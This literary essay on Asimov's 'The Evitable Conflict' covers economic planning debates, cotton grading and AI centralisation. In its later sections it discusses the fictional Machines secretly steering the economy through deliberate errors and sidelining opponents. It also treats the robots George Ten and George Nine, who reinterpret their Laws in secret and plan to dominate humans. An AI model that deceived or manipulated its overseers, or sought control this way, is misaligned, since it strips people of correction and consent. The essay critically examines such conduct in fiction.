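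But a computer can't calculate a useful shadow price from the wrong data. Lange's reply deals only with the difficulty of the calculation, not with Hayek's 1945 argument that the data are scattered among millions of people. Despite his joke, Lange also wrote that some economic processes were too complex for any computer, and that the market would have to confirm the computer's forecasts. The Machines, which came out of ten rounds of brains designing better brains, may be able to handle that complexity, but they still partly depend on the market to confirm their forecasts. The Eastern Machine may predict that people will like a new yeast, but it can't be sure until they have tried it.

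### Instruments that grade cotton

Mackenzie thinks machines still can't replace the cotton buyers in 2052. In the United States, instruments had taken over most of the grading long before that. According to the US Department of Agriculture's *Cotton Classing Services*, the department tests a sample from every bale grown in the country. Its instruments measure colour, the amount of trash, and the length, strength, uniformity, fineness and maturity of the fibres. The laboratories stay within one degree of 70 Fahrenheit so that results from different offices agree. Mackenzie's buyer judges an entire lot by a tuft from one bale, so the department's results would give a Machine more information about the cotton than he could.

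Instruments took over cotton grading gradually. USDA's *Revision of Cotton Classification Procedures for Determining Cotton Leaf Grade* (2012) still listed leaf grade, which depends on how much leaf is mixed in with the cotton, among the qualities people judged by hand. Instruments now determine that too. Other countries have moved more slowly, and people still grade much of the world's crop by hand and eye, as van der Sluijs (2026) notes in *A Comprehensive Guide to the Classification of Upland Cotton*.

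A spinning mill only needs to know how cotton will behave, so a machine doesn't have to judge it as a buyer does. Mackenzie seems to assume that it would, which is why it matters to him that nobody knows what the buyer is feeling for. The department's instruments measure properties that are useful for selling and processing cotton, whether or not a buyer can feel them.

People still inspect every sample by eye for what the department calls extraneous matter, such as bark, grass and plastic. *Cotton Classing, Testing, and Standards* (1957), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines this as any substance in a sample that isn't discernible in the official cotton standards. Even this job may not last, since CottonWorks' *Cotton Fiber Classification* reports that the department is moving towards grading entirely by instrument.

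Mackenzie picked a poor example, but he makes a better argument when he tells Byerley that people are still needed to discover new data and think of new concepts to test. Somebody had to decide that the strength of a fibre was worth measuring, and build an instrument to measure it, before any computer could use the result. Similarly, the Machine in Mexico couldn't take the number of women into account until somebody decided that it was worth measuring.

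### Whether modern AI changes the dispute

A computer can now learn some skills from examples, without anyone explaining them. Given measurements of 10,000 tufts and the class a buyer gave each, it could look for a pattern and try to predict the class of the next one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, think that powerful AI could weaken Hayek's argument in this way. In their economic model of who should control a firm's assets and decisions, AI turns what a local manager knows into something headquarters can own, and lets headquarters process far more information. Both changes favour central control, especially where the parts of a business are worth more together than apart. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they consider the early evidence largely consistent with this.

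Their conclusion depends on who has the knowledge that is hard to write down. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to their paper, Goldfarb points out that headquarters often has it. A café chain's head office may understand marketing and supply better than it can explain them, while the local staff follow a manual. AI could give the owner of a single restaurant the same skills, and she might then no longer need the chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of a firm can support such broad conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

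His doubt seems fair, because even a very large firm can use prices from outside the firm. Mises had made a similar point about the publicly owned enterprises of his day, whose managers could tell whether a change was worth making because private businesses were buying and selling around them. The Machines advise the whole world, so if everyone took their advice, there would be no outside prices left to use.

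*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a simulated planner with simulated markets. Each artificial economy had 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner received inaccurate figures for demand, solved input-output equations like the ones for power and steel, and served essential needs first. In the markets, firms adjusted their output as prices changed. A separate program scored the results for shortages, inequality, pollution and other losses. In the ten main runs, the planner's average loss was 0.10, against 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for one with more trading between places and more protection against risk. The planner also won five more rounds in which a search program looked for conditions that would make the planner lose.

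This result gives the Machines only limited support because, as Fernández Salguero warns, the design favours the planner and doesn't show that planning is better. Only the planner could use the full table of what each sector needs from the others. In a typical run, about 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm. The program also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, so the planner could not lose points for abusing its power. The table is the most serious problem for a comparison with Hayek, who doubted that a planner could ever get all the information needed to fill it in.

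Innovation is another weak point. The simulation treats it only as a possible loss, and neither the planner nor the firms can invent a product or a better way of making one. The Eastern Machine has to account for new strains of yeast every month and a new way of extracting iodine, so last year's table would soon be inaccurate.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that centralisation could give people less reason to invest in their own skills. If that happened under the Machines, fewer people would know a trade well enough to notice when the Machines missed something.

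## Whether humanity loses its say in its own future

The Society for Humanity already worries about what people lose by leaving their planning to the Machines. Ngoma says its members claim that the Machines are destroying human initiative. Mackenzie says they think a Machine takes away a man's soul, and Byerley says they hate being "the Machine's office-boy". No member speaks for himself in the story, so all of this comes from people who think the members are crackpots, reactionaries or saboteurs. Byerley travelled round the world to question four officials, but he doesn't seem to have talked to Vrasayana, Villafranca or any of the steel directors. The Society holds its annual conference in New York, where he governs, so he could easily have attended.

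### What the Society could say for itself

The members of the Society for Humanity have a better case than their critics allow. Nobody blames an office-boy for the contents of the messages he carries, but an executive who follows a Machine's answer is still responsible for the result. If Villafranca told the truth, he followed the Machine's answer exactly and lost charge of his canal as a result.

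Byerley also describes the members as men who feel "strong enough to decide for themselves what is best for themselves". He means this as a warning, but most adults would say the same of themselves. People usually want to make some of their own decisions, even when somebody else would make them better. A woman who plans her garden badly would not thank a neighbour for creeping in at night to move the roses, however well the roses did afterwards. (The garden is not in the story.)

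Ngoma answers the Society by pointing to Capital City and asking whether it looks as if the human race were running out of initiative. People in the Tropics are certainly busy, and have even wiped out the tsetse fly and the malaria mosquito, but people can work hard on plans they had no part in making. Asimov doesn't say whether people or the Machine decided that Mexico needed a canal, which is what the Society would want to know.

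Mackenzie answers that the Machine is only a tool, like mathematics or writing. If Calvin is right, the comparison fails, because the Machine changes its answer depending on who is asking, in order to control what he does with it, whereas a table of logarithms gives everyone the same number. The Society's members are well placed to notice this, because they run the factories and receive the answers.

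The Society's claim to speak for humanity is weaker. The power its members have lost is mostly power over other people. A steelworker never decided how much steel to make. He took orders from a director, who now takes orders from the Machines. Few of the 3.3 billion people on Earth ever had the kind of say that the Society's members want back, and nothing suggests that the members would share it. Still, a worker who hated a director's decisions could go on strike, or vote for a government that would restrain him. A Machine of the kind Calvin describes would probably predict the strike and plan around it.

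### Byerley's wars

Byerley begins the evening on the Machines' side. His defence of them rests on his theory of history, in which each great conflict ended because of a change that had little to do with the fighting:

| Period | What people fought over | What ended it, according to Byerley |
|---|---|---|
| 16th to 18th centuries | Whether the Habsburgs or the French royal houses would rule Europe | The new social atmosphere in France in 1789, which brought down the Bourbons and eventually the Habsburgs |
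| The same centuries | Whether Europe would be Catholic or Protestant | Industrialism in England and nationalism on the continent |
| 19th and 20th centuries | Which European powers would control which parts of the rest of the world | The spread of nationalism to the rest of the world |
| 20th century | Adam Smith or Karl Marx | Positronic robots and travel between the planets |

Byerley argues that people need the Machines even if conflicts fade by themselves, because atomic weapons have made it too dangerous to wait for the next conflict to fade. He expects the Machines to remove its economic causes before it starts.

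Asimov held a similar view of history. *Isaac Asimov's FOUNDATION Novels* quotes his claim that "scientific-economic change is master and political change the servant". The article also argues that he was inconsistent, because he believed that hate, fear and hunger would never change and that history repeats itself in outline. Byerley's hopes for the Machines have the same problem. The Machines have ended shortages, but people could still fight over prejudices and old grievances. Ngoma still despises the pale people of the colder countries, Szegeczowska wouldn't take a Northerner's word about a mine, and Byerley himself thinks that the East and the Tropics might want revenge for past humiliations.

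Byerley's claim that force never really settles anything is also too strong. He keeps repeating that people thought Europe could not be half one thing and half another, which sounds like Abraham Lincoln's warning in 1858 that the United States could not endure "half slave and half free", a question that a war did settle. Calvin also tells the reporter that the last World War, just before she was born, was the end of nationalism. Perhaps people were simply exhausted, but the war seems to have contributed. Byerley could still give up most of his examples and be right to think that humanity can't risk another large war, because his fear of atomic war doesn't depend on the theory.

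When Byerley explains that the robots arrived just in time, Calvin calls their arrival a *deus ex machina* "in a double sense". The Latin phrase means "god from the machine" and refers to the crane that lowered an actor playing a god onto the ancient stage to resolve the plot. Byerley smiles and says he has never heard her pun before. Later that evening she tells him much the same thing in earnest, and he says, "How horrible!"

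Byerley's views are consistent. He was content for people to take the Machines' advice as long as they understood what they were doing and could stop. At the start, he thinks people follow the Machines because it is the wisest course "and men knew it". But if Calvin is right, a manager doesn't know what purpose an answer serves, and disobeying it doesn't free him.

### "It never had any, really"

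Byerley says that if Calvin is right, the Society is right too, and humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that humanity never had one. She could have argued this from Byerley's own theory, in which unplanned changes keep making wars pointless. If history works like that, the Machines haven't taken control from anyone.

Ching's family would have been an even better example. His great-grandfather died in the Japanese invasion of China, and his grandfather lived through the civil war of the 1940s. In each case, only the man's children knew or cared what had happened to him. A worker at Tientsin in 2052, who has lost his job because a Machine closed his vat, can have another one in Ceylon. He has no more control over large events than Ching's ancestors had, but he is fed and safe, and somebody has kept track of him.

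COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"*, a short introduction to the story, finds both attitudes in it: anxiety about losing control to machines, and the idea that people have never had control. Calvin relies on the second idea and takes it too far. In Byerley's account, the countries outside Europe "decided" that they could live without European rulers. Nationalism spread because millions of people wanted countries of their own, and industry grew because people built mills. None of them controlled the outcome, but each had a small part in it and could argue with the others about what to do. People also made a very large decision about their own future when they decided to build the Machines.

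Even if people had always been at the mercy of forces they didn't understand, being at the mercy of the Machines would be different. To use an example that isn't from the story, a farmer might lose his crop one year because there is no rain, and lose the same crop another year because the owner of a dam has shut the gate. He can ask the owner why he did it, offer him money, take him to court or campaign for a law against it, but he can't do any of this with the weather.

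Unlike the weather, the Machines react to what people do. If a farmer studies the rainfall and digs a well, the rain won't change in a way that undoes his work. People have gained a good deal of control over their lives this way, as Ngoma's people did when they got rid of the mosquitoes. But the Machines learn from whatever a manager does, and if Calvin is right, he can't get an explanation from them, take them to court or vote them out.

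Calvin's best reply is that the Machines mean well. A drought can ruin a farmer and starve his children, but a dam owner who controlled the farmer's water and obeyed the First Law would at least make sure the children ate. She compares the Machines with the hunger and war that most people have lived with, rather than with an ideal freedom that hardly anyone has had. The comparison is fair if she is right about what the Machines want.

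People can influence the Machines only as long as the Machines allow it. Calvin says that the Machines take account of human psychology as a whole, and the Eastern Machine keeps supplying an expensive diet to one fussy strain of yeast because customers like the taste. But she also expects the Machines to override people's wishes whenever those wishes stand in the way of what is good for them.

In Asimov's *Foundation* stories, a science called psychohistory predicts how large populations will behave. Käkelä argues in *Managing and Manipulating History* that the future is fixed only for the masses, and that the few people who know the predictions can still choose what to do about them. In "The Evitable Conflict" only the four Machines have that freedom, and even the head of the world government lacks it.

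### The title and the price of peace

Byerley calls the old wars "inevitable" because people at the time thought they had to fight them. He shows that the wars were pointless, but not that anyone could have avoided them. In her last speech, Calvin goes further and says all conflicts are now "evitable", meaning that the Machines can avoid them. She adds that the Machines are now the only thing people can't avoid.

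The title refers to a single conflict, but Asimov doesn't say which one. It is probably the final war that Byerley fears, but it could also be the one he is about to start. He wants to use the law to crush a group over whether humans or Machines should run the economy. People have fought over similar questions before, and by his own theory the fighting never settled them. If Calvin talks him out of it, a human will have avoided at least one conflict.

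Calvin's claim that peace makes up for the loss of control is hard to dismiss, but its strength depends on how likely it is that, without the Machines, humanity would destroy itself in a war. If such a war were certain, she would be right, because people would lose their say in the future anyway. Neither she nor Byerley gives a figure for the risk. If it were 1 per cent a year, the chance of such a war within a century would be about 63 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would be under 10 per cent. Someone might reasonably accept the Machines in the first case and refuse them in the second.

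The Machines may not be the only cause of the peace, either. By Calvin's account, nationalism ended before she was born, and the nations gradually grouped themselves into Regions. The Regions have had a single government since 2044, about two years after the Eastern Machine began serious work. A world without rival nations might have stayed at peace even if it had used ordinary computers instead of the Machines.

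Calvin also says that the new arrangement is "for all time". A patient lets a surgeon put him to sleep because he expects to wake up. People might likewise hand over their economy for twenty dangerous years but refuse to do it permanently. Käkelä (2017), in *Lectio praecursoria*, finds that managing society often causes resentment in Asimov's fiction because it limits individual freedom. According to Käkelä, Asimov seldom calls for democracy in response, and more often concludes that the guardians must stay secret and outside the society they guard. Calvin reaches the same conclusion about the Machines.

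The peace Calvin describes still has one conflict in it, though it is far better than a war. She calls the Machines' control of the economy "the greatest of weapons", and she thinks they are using it on the Society. Vrasayana has lost his factory to an enemy he didn't know he had.

### Four contented officials

The four Vice-Co-ordinators show what life under the Machines is like, at least for people in high office. Szegeczowska, who has thought about it most, says a Machine can only ever tell people that a certain course is best for them, and the best course for Europe is to depend on the North. She compares Europe with Greece under the Romans. The Greeks had ruined themselves with war, and Rome gave them some four hundred years of peace for philosophy and art. "It was a sort of death, but it was restful," she says. Byerley reminds her that Rome fell. When she replies that there are no barbarians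 left, he says that people can be their own barbarians.

The Society could use Europe as its chief evidence. The population is shrinking, and the Region has added nothing radically new to human culture. But the population has been falling for fifty years, and the Machines have done serious work for only about ten, so they can't have started the decline. The Tropics also have a Machine, yet they are booming, partly because Europe's more energetic men move there. The Machines don't seem to destroy strong initiative, but they may do little to revive it in places like Europe, where the Machine apparently advises the Region to remain dependent.

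Ching doesn't mind having nothing to decide. "We left it all to the Machine," he says of Vrasayana's old plant. On his office wall he keeps an old map of an acre or two of farmland, showing the hut where his grandfather was born. He has also marked the farm on the official map beside it, too faintly for anyone else to see. With that family history, he may well value peace and food more than a job with real decisions to make.

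Ngoma and Mackenzie are proud of their work because they believe people are still in charge. If Calvin is right, Mackenzie, despite his technical training, is the most mistaken of the four. He thinks the Machine waits for people to ask it the right questions, but it also acts without being asked.

None of the four officials has heard Calvin's theory, so their contentment doesn't show that people would accept it. Byerley is horrified by it. When Calvin mentions to the reporter that the Machines were running the world by 2044, he says "Yes, but--" and she cuts him off with "No buts!" The officials are also an unusual group. Byerley didn't ask any of the workers who lost their jobs at Tientsin how they felt about being moved to Ceylon.

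### If Byerley is a robot

Calvin believes that Byerley, the man she is talking to, is a robot. The rumour began in "Evidence", when he ran for mayor in 2032 and a rival politician, Francis Quinn, claimed that nobody had ever seen him eat or sleep. A heckler dared Byerley to hit him in front of a huge audience, and Byerley knocked him down. Since a robot can't hit a human being, this seemed to show that Byerley was human. Calvin told the press that he was, and he won the election. Afterwards she told him that a robot could have thrown the punch if the heckler had been a robot too.

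In "Evidence", Susan Calvin tells Stephen Byerley that a secret robot ruler would be ideal, and he objects only that a robot's brain might not be good enough for the job. Twenty years later, in "The Evitable Conflict", she tells him that robots are secretly running the world, and he calls it horrible. If Byerley is a robot, he has been a secret robot ruler himself, as mayor, as Regional Co-ordinator and then as World Co-ordinator.

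If Byerley is a robot, his horror could still be sincere. Voters could remove him and the Congress has to agree to his laws, while the Machines have no such limits. He might think that people can safely accept a robot ruler only on those terms. But the voters didn't know they were electing a robot, and in 2032 there were strict rules against using robots on inhabited worlds. He might also be pretending, to keep his secret. Calvin would be an odd person to pretend to, because she guessed the secret long ago and approves of it. When she says "Perhaps how wonderful!" she may even be trying to comfort him. Whether he is a robot doesn't affect the merit of his objection.

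Even if Byerley is human, he has steered people himself. He told Calvin in "Evidence" that his own men had spread the story that he could not hit anyone, so that somebody would challenge him to try. He called this a "shyster trick" and said its emotional effects had made his election certain, as he intended. The voters could have chosen somebody else, much as a steel manager can ignore a Machine that has already allowed for his habits.

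"Evidence" makes Byerley's plan to ban the Society for Humanity look worse. In 2032 he refused an X-ray on grounds of privacy and promised to protect other people's rights if elected. In 2052 he is willing to keep everyone in the Society out of responsible work. If he is human, power or fear has changed him. If he is a robot, he would be removing the people who most object to robot rule from every important post in the world, and the Society's fears would be more justified than its members realise. He also has an old grievance, since the Society grew out of the Fundamentalists, who organised the mob that tried to shout him down in 2032.

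The First Law might not stop a robot from ordering such a ban. When people asked how a robot could be a prosecutor, Calvin answered that he would be protecting the greater number by exposing a dangerous person, and would leave the punishment to others. She later explains the Machines in nearly the same way. If Byerley is a robot, he and the Machines would be applying the same kind of reasoning to the same people, and only their methods would differ. His ban would hurt more of them, but the Congress would have to debate it, and the people who lost their jobs would know who was responsible and why, and could campaign for repeal. The Machines do less harm, but the people they harm have nothing to appeal against.

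Byerley died about four years after the talk by the fire. Calvin tells the reporter that he "arranged to die, because he knew we needed him no longer". If he was a robot, he left without telling anyone, as she had said a good robot ruler would, but she doesn't expect the Machines to leave.

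## What Asimov and his readers have made of the Machines

Asimov returned to the Machines in 1974, in "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him". The story is set more than a century after Calvin's death, and the Machines are gone. People distrust robots so much that Keith Harriman, the research director of U.S. Robots, expects the Moon colony to ban them, and the government is about to give the company two years to close. Harriman turns for help to an experimental robot, George Ten, and mentions what became of the Machines while explaining how things got so bad.

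### How the Machines ended

Harriman says that the Machines solved the ecological problems threatening human society and then "phased themselves out". They had reasoned that if they stayed, people would use them as a crutch and be harmed by it, so the First Law required them to go. Robertson, who controls the company, believes they had steered humanity "through the rapids and shoals of history" for a generation. They also helped bring about the invention of a small, clean power source, and in Harriman's opinion nothing since has done as much for people's comfort.

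The dates fit the earlier story fairly well. Harriman speaks of two centuries of success at U.S. Robots, and Asimov dates the company to 1982 in the opening of *I, Robot*, so Harriman is probably speaking in about 2180. He places the Machines a century earlier, and since the Eastern Machine began serious work in about 2042, they may have run the world for thirty or forty years. But Byerley praised the Machines for ending want and hoped they would prevent war, while Harriman talks only about what they did for ecology, perhaps because readers worried about it much more in 1974 than in 1950.

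The 1974 story makes Calvin's picture of the Machines more believable, but it doesn't confirm her explanation of the errors. Harriman says the Machines limited themselves "of their own accord", so they did more than answer the questions people put to them. They also judged what was good for people in general and applied the First Law to it, as she said they would. But Harriman never mentions the Society for Humanity, deliberate errors, or anybody losing a job. Even if the surplus steel of 2052 had been an honest mistake and Vrasayana had been unlucky, the Machines could still have shut themselves down later for the same reason.

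It also contradicts Susan Calvin's claim to Byerley that conflicts would be avoidable "for all time" and that only the Machines were now inevitable, since the Machines seem to have lasted only about another thirty years. She could have foreseen this from her own argument, in which the Machines preserve themselves only for humanity's sake.

The Machines' reason for leaving is also awkward for Calvin, because a worry about becoming a crutch is nearly the same as the Society's complaint that they were destroying human initiative. If Calvin and Harriman are both right, the Machines pushed the Society's members out of their posts and then adopted their opinion a generation later. This isn't necessarily inconsistent. A doctor may give a patient crutches and later take them away, even though taking them away too soon would have done harm. In 2052 the loss of the Machines might have led to a war.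 Once the crisis was over, the harm of depending on them may have outweighed the good they could still do. Even so, Vrasayana might have felt he was owed compensation for his factory.

Nobody explains how Harriman knows why the Machines left. The Machines that Calvin described did not give their reasons, so either they explained themselves at the end or he is repeating somebody's guess.

### Whether this answers Byerley

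Byerley objected that humankind had lost its say in its own future. By Harriman's time people seem to have it back. A Global Executive governs the Earth, and officials called Conservers, second only to the Executive, look after the environment. U.S. Robots has to plead with one of them, Gunnar Eisenmuth, for time. No one mentions the war that Byerley expected if people abandoned the Machines, though an orderly withdrawal after the worst was over is much safer than the sudden collapse he had in mind.

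But the Machines decided when to give people their say back, and there is no sign that they asked anyone first. A prisoner whose jailer unlocks the door is free, and has reason to be glad he had that jailer and not another, but he couldn't have opened the door himself. Byerley could accept everything Harriman says about the Machines' good character and still call the arrangement horrible.

Harriman wishes the Machines had stayed. He says that by leaving, they reinforced humanity's "Frankenstein complex", the fear that an artificial man will turn on its maker. He doesn't explain why a machine that switches itself off should make people more afraid of being replaced. Perhaps people took it as an admission that their fear was justified. Harriman also has a company to save, so he has reason to regret anything that made robots less welcome.

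Harriman later tells Eisenmuth that people have lived in "an uneasy truce with nature" ever since, afraid to move in any direction and inclined to distrust all scientific advance. He is trying to sell Eisenmuth a new product and may be exaggerating. But if he is right, the Machines left so that people would manage on their own, and a century later people still hardly dared to act. Calvin had credited the Machines with understanding human psychology as a whole. Either they misjudged it, or they had stayed too long, in which case the Society was right about the damage they were doing. Harriman also offers a third explanation, that the near-disaster itself frightened people off new ideas, which would clear the Machines of all blame.

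### The robots that mean to stay

George Ten belongs to a new series of robots with a capacity for judgement. An ordinary robot starts by obeying everybody, and if it can't avoid harming someone, it harms as few people as possible. Harriman thinks this won't work on Earth, where children, criminals and fools will also be giving orders. So George can learn to weigh people by their intelligence, maturity and sense of responsibility.

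George asks for an earlier model, George Nine, to check his reasoning, and then proposes that U.S. Robots make robot animals instead, because people fear robots that look like rivals. The animals' brains would be so small and simple that they wouldn't need the Three Laws. Harriman demonstrates a robot bird that catches only one species of fruit fly, and Eisenmuth is delighted. Harriman expects that people who get used to robot birds and worms will eventually accept robot men. He tells himself that George deserves no more credit for the idea than a slide rule would.

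Then he puts the two Georges into storage, where they talk in whispers. Over about a month, they agree that "a human being" in the Laws should mean whoever is fittest "by mind, character, and knowledge", regardless of shape or material. George Ten asks which of the reasoning individuals George Nine has met is the fittest, and George Nine answers, "You." They conclude that the Laws protect robots like themselves ahead of everyone else, and that such robots must eventually dominate. George Ten devised the robot animals with this in mind.

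In *The Complete Robot*, Asimov called his story "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" "clearly a Robot-as-Menace story", the kind he had got sick of as a teenager. He also insisted that he had kept strictly to the Three Laws. He was entitled to say so, because the story's robots, the Georges, decide who counts as human under the Laws but never decide to break one.

On Calvin's account, the Machines did something similar when they took the First Law to protect humanity instead of a human being. The Georges' version is much worse, since it lets them put themselves first, but in both cases the robots reinterpret the law on their own without telling anyone. Harriman even orders George to keep their project secret, because people would reject a solution that came from a robot. Alone under the hologram, he thinks that Calvin surely would have asked robots for help too.

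An official who watched only the results would have had trouble telling the Machines from the Georges, because both gave good advice and the people who took it prospered. The Machines then gave up their power, while the Georges are waiting in a storeroom to take power. Calvin's reason for trusting the Machines, that they had the whole of the First Law, also applies to the Georges.

Checking each other's work doesn't help either. George Ten sensibly wants a second opinion, because he finds it hard to abandon a line of thought once he has created it, but George Nine has almost the same brain and reaches the same conclusion. The four Machines also rely on one another's results, and all come from one series of designs.

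### Where Asimov's sympathies lay

The 1974 story can't show what Asimov had in mind in 1949, when he wrote "The Evitable Conflict". For the later story he needed a world in which people had turned against robots, and four benevolent computers running everything would not have fit. His general remarks about robots are a better guide, though not a conclusive one. A University of Michigan page on his books quotes his introduction to *The Rest of the Robots*, where he says that he soon tired of tales in which robots destroyed their creator. He "resented the purely faustian interpretation of science", the idea that people who seek too much knowledge lose their souls, as Faust did by bargaining with the devil.

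In "The Evitable Conflict", the members of the Society for Humanity claim that the Machine robs man of his soul, and Mackenzie calls them reactionaries for it. Asimov resented this complaint, so he probably didn't want readers to side with the Society from the start. Yet near the end he has Byerley, the most powerful man in the world, realise that the Society may have been right.

Asimov wrote in 1982 that he "promptly fell in love" with Calvin when he introduced her in "Liar!", and that she asks no favours and beats the men at their own game. He doesn't mention the Machines in this note on her stories. He was fond of her but still let her be wrong. In "Liar!", she believes Herbie when he tells her that a younger colleague loves her, because she wants it to be true.

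Reger reads "The Evitable Conflict" as the beginning of Asimov's belief in political centralisation, and in systems that make people cooperate even against their inclinations. The main evidence is a 1987 editorial, "Unification", in which Asimov answered a patriotic reader who disliked seeing the United States absorbed into larger unions in science fiction. He argued that peoples who quarrel among themselves fall to more united ones, as the Greek city-states fell to Macedon and then to Rome. He wrote that either a distant bureaucrat or the neighbourhood bully was going to govern him, and "I may be wrong, but I vote for the distant bureaucrat."

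Szegeczowska uses the same piece of history in the 1950 story, which supports Reger because it shows that Asimov already had the idea then. But in his editorial, Asimov is much more cheerful about big government than she is about the Roman peace.

The editorial has a bigger problem as an explanation of the story's ending, because Byerley is himself the distant bureaucrat. He runs a world government, the most centralised there had yet been, and he calls the Machines' control horrible. Someone could easily agree with Asimov about world government and with Byerley about the Machines. Asimov also said that he would vote for the bureaucrat, but nobody can vote for or against a Machine.

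Asimov also did not trust a central body merely because it was central. Reger quotes him in 1975 describing the United Nations as "a rather despicable forum used for private nationalistic ambitions". His later novels turned against the idea of a galactic empire and ended up with a single mind shared by the whole galaxy. He kept writing about guardians who act in secret, but had them do far worse things than the Machines did. In *Robots and Empire*, the novel with the Zeroth Law, two robots let a plot to make the Earth slowly uninhabitable go ahead because it will drive people out to settle the galaxy. This seems well beyond the minimal harm that Calvin told Byerley a Machine could do to a person.

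### Hopeful, alarmed or undecided

Most readers who have written about the story accept Calvin's explanation of the errors but differ over how to feel about it. Stanisław Lem, the Polish author of *Solaris*, reportedly praised its central theme in his two-volume study *Fantastyka i futurologia* as valuable both empirically and for thinking about the future. Yet the same study paints a very unfavourable picture of American science fiction, according to *Zwierciadło człowieczeństwa*, a Polish article on artificial intelligence in fiction.

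Lem called the theme valuable, but he may not have welcomed the future it describes. A writer interested in forecasting could easily find value in how gradually the Machines gain control. People ask for help with yeast and canals, the help is good, and after ten years an official like Ching leaves nearly everything to the Machine. This happens without a revolt or any single decision to let the Machines rule.

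The reviewer at the website Asimov Reviews admires the idea less and calls the story weak and largely uninteresting. The reviewer finds no action in it and says an "overall sense of ennui and helplessness (if not despair)" spoils its reasonably well-rounded world, but still thinks it a fitting climax to *I, Robot* because of its "golden picture" of a world under the Three Laws. The story supports both reactions, though they seem to conflict. The world of 2052 is golden in that everyone eats. The helplessness comes from the people in charge, who have almost nothing to do, and from Byerley, who learns that the one thing he wants to do won't work. That helplessness may be less a flaw in the telling than the thing Byerley is complaining about.

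The reviewer also has trouble fitting the story into Asimov's main future history, where the Machines don't run Earth. The reviewer assumes that the Machines eventually turned themselves off for humanity's good, which is what Harriman says happened, and wishes that R. Daneel Olivaw, one of the two robots in *Robots and Empire*, had shown as much sense.

A reference article from EBSCO describes machines that "rule Earth" and make human conflicts avoidable "while making themselves indispensable". This is close to Calvin's last speech, but she called the Machines inevitable, and something inevitable will be there whether or not people need it. The crutch that Harriman talks about is an example of something indispensable, and the Machines seem to have left because they thought it was bad to be indispensable. The 2004 film *I, Robot* takes the alarmed view to its limit, giving a similar role to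 a computer called V.I.K.I. that uses violence to take control.

Deseret News considers the question open, because Asimov stops while Calvin and Byerley still disagree and leaves readers to decide. The wording of the scene mostly supports this reading. Calvin says only "Perhaps how wonderful!", and "perhaps" is quite a hesitation for a woman who is seldom unsure of herself. But she then says, without hedging, that all conflicts are finally avoidable.

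Calvin has the last line of dialogue, but the story ends with the fire that has been burning behind quartz in Byerley's room all evening. When Byerley reaches the end of his tour of the Regions, the fire is dying, and Asimov describes him as sombre, "his mood matching the sinking flame". After Calvin's speech the fire goes out and "only a curl of smoke was left to indicate its place". Asimov could have had Byerley press a button to relight it if he had wanted a cheerful ending. Because he has tied the flame to Byerley's mood, the closing image fits Byerley's side of the argument more than Calvin's, though a dying fire is also just a common way to end a long conversation.

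The weight of Calvin's approval depends on the edition. In *I, Robot*, her farewell to the reporter comes straight after the smoke that ends the story and makes the book's ending more hopeful, though the hope is hers and she gives the reporter no chance to dispute it. BBC Radio 4 also put the story last when it dramatised *I, Robot* in five fifteen-minute episodes in February 2017.

*The Complete Robot*, Asimov's 1982 collection, leaves out Calvin's farewell and ends the story with the smoke. The next story is also about Calvin, who is nearly eighty and as sharp as ever. In the one after that, Harriman says that the Machines have switched themselves off.
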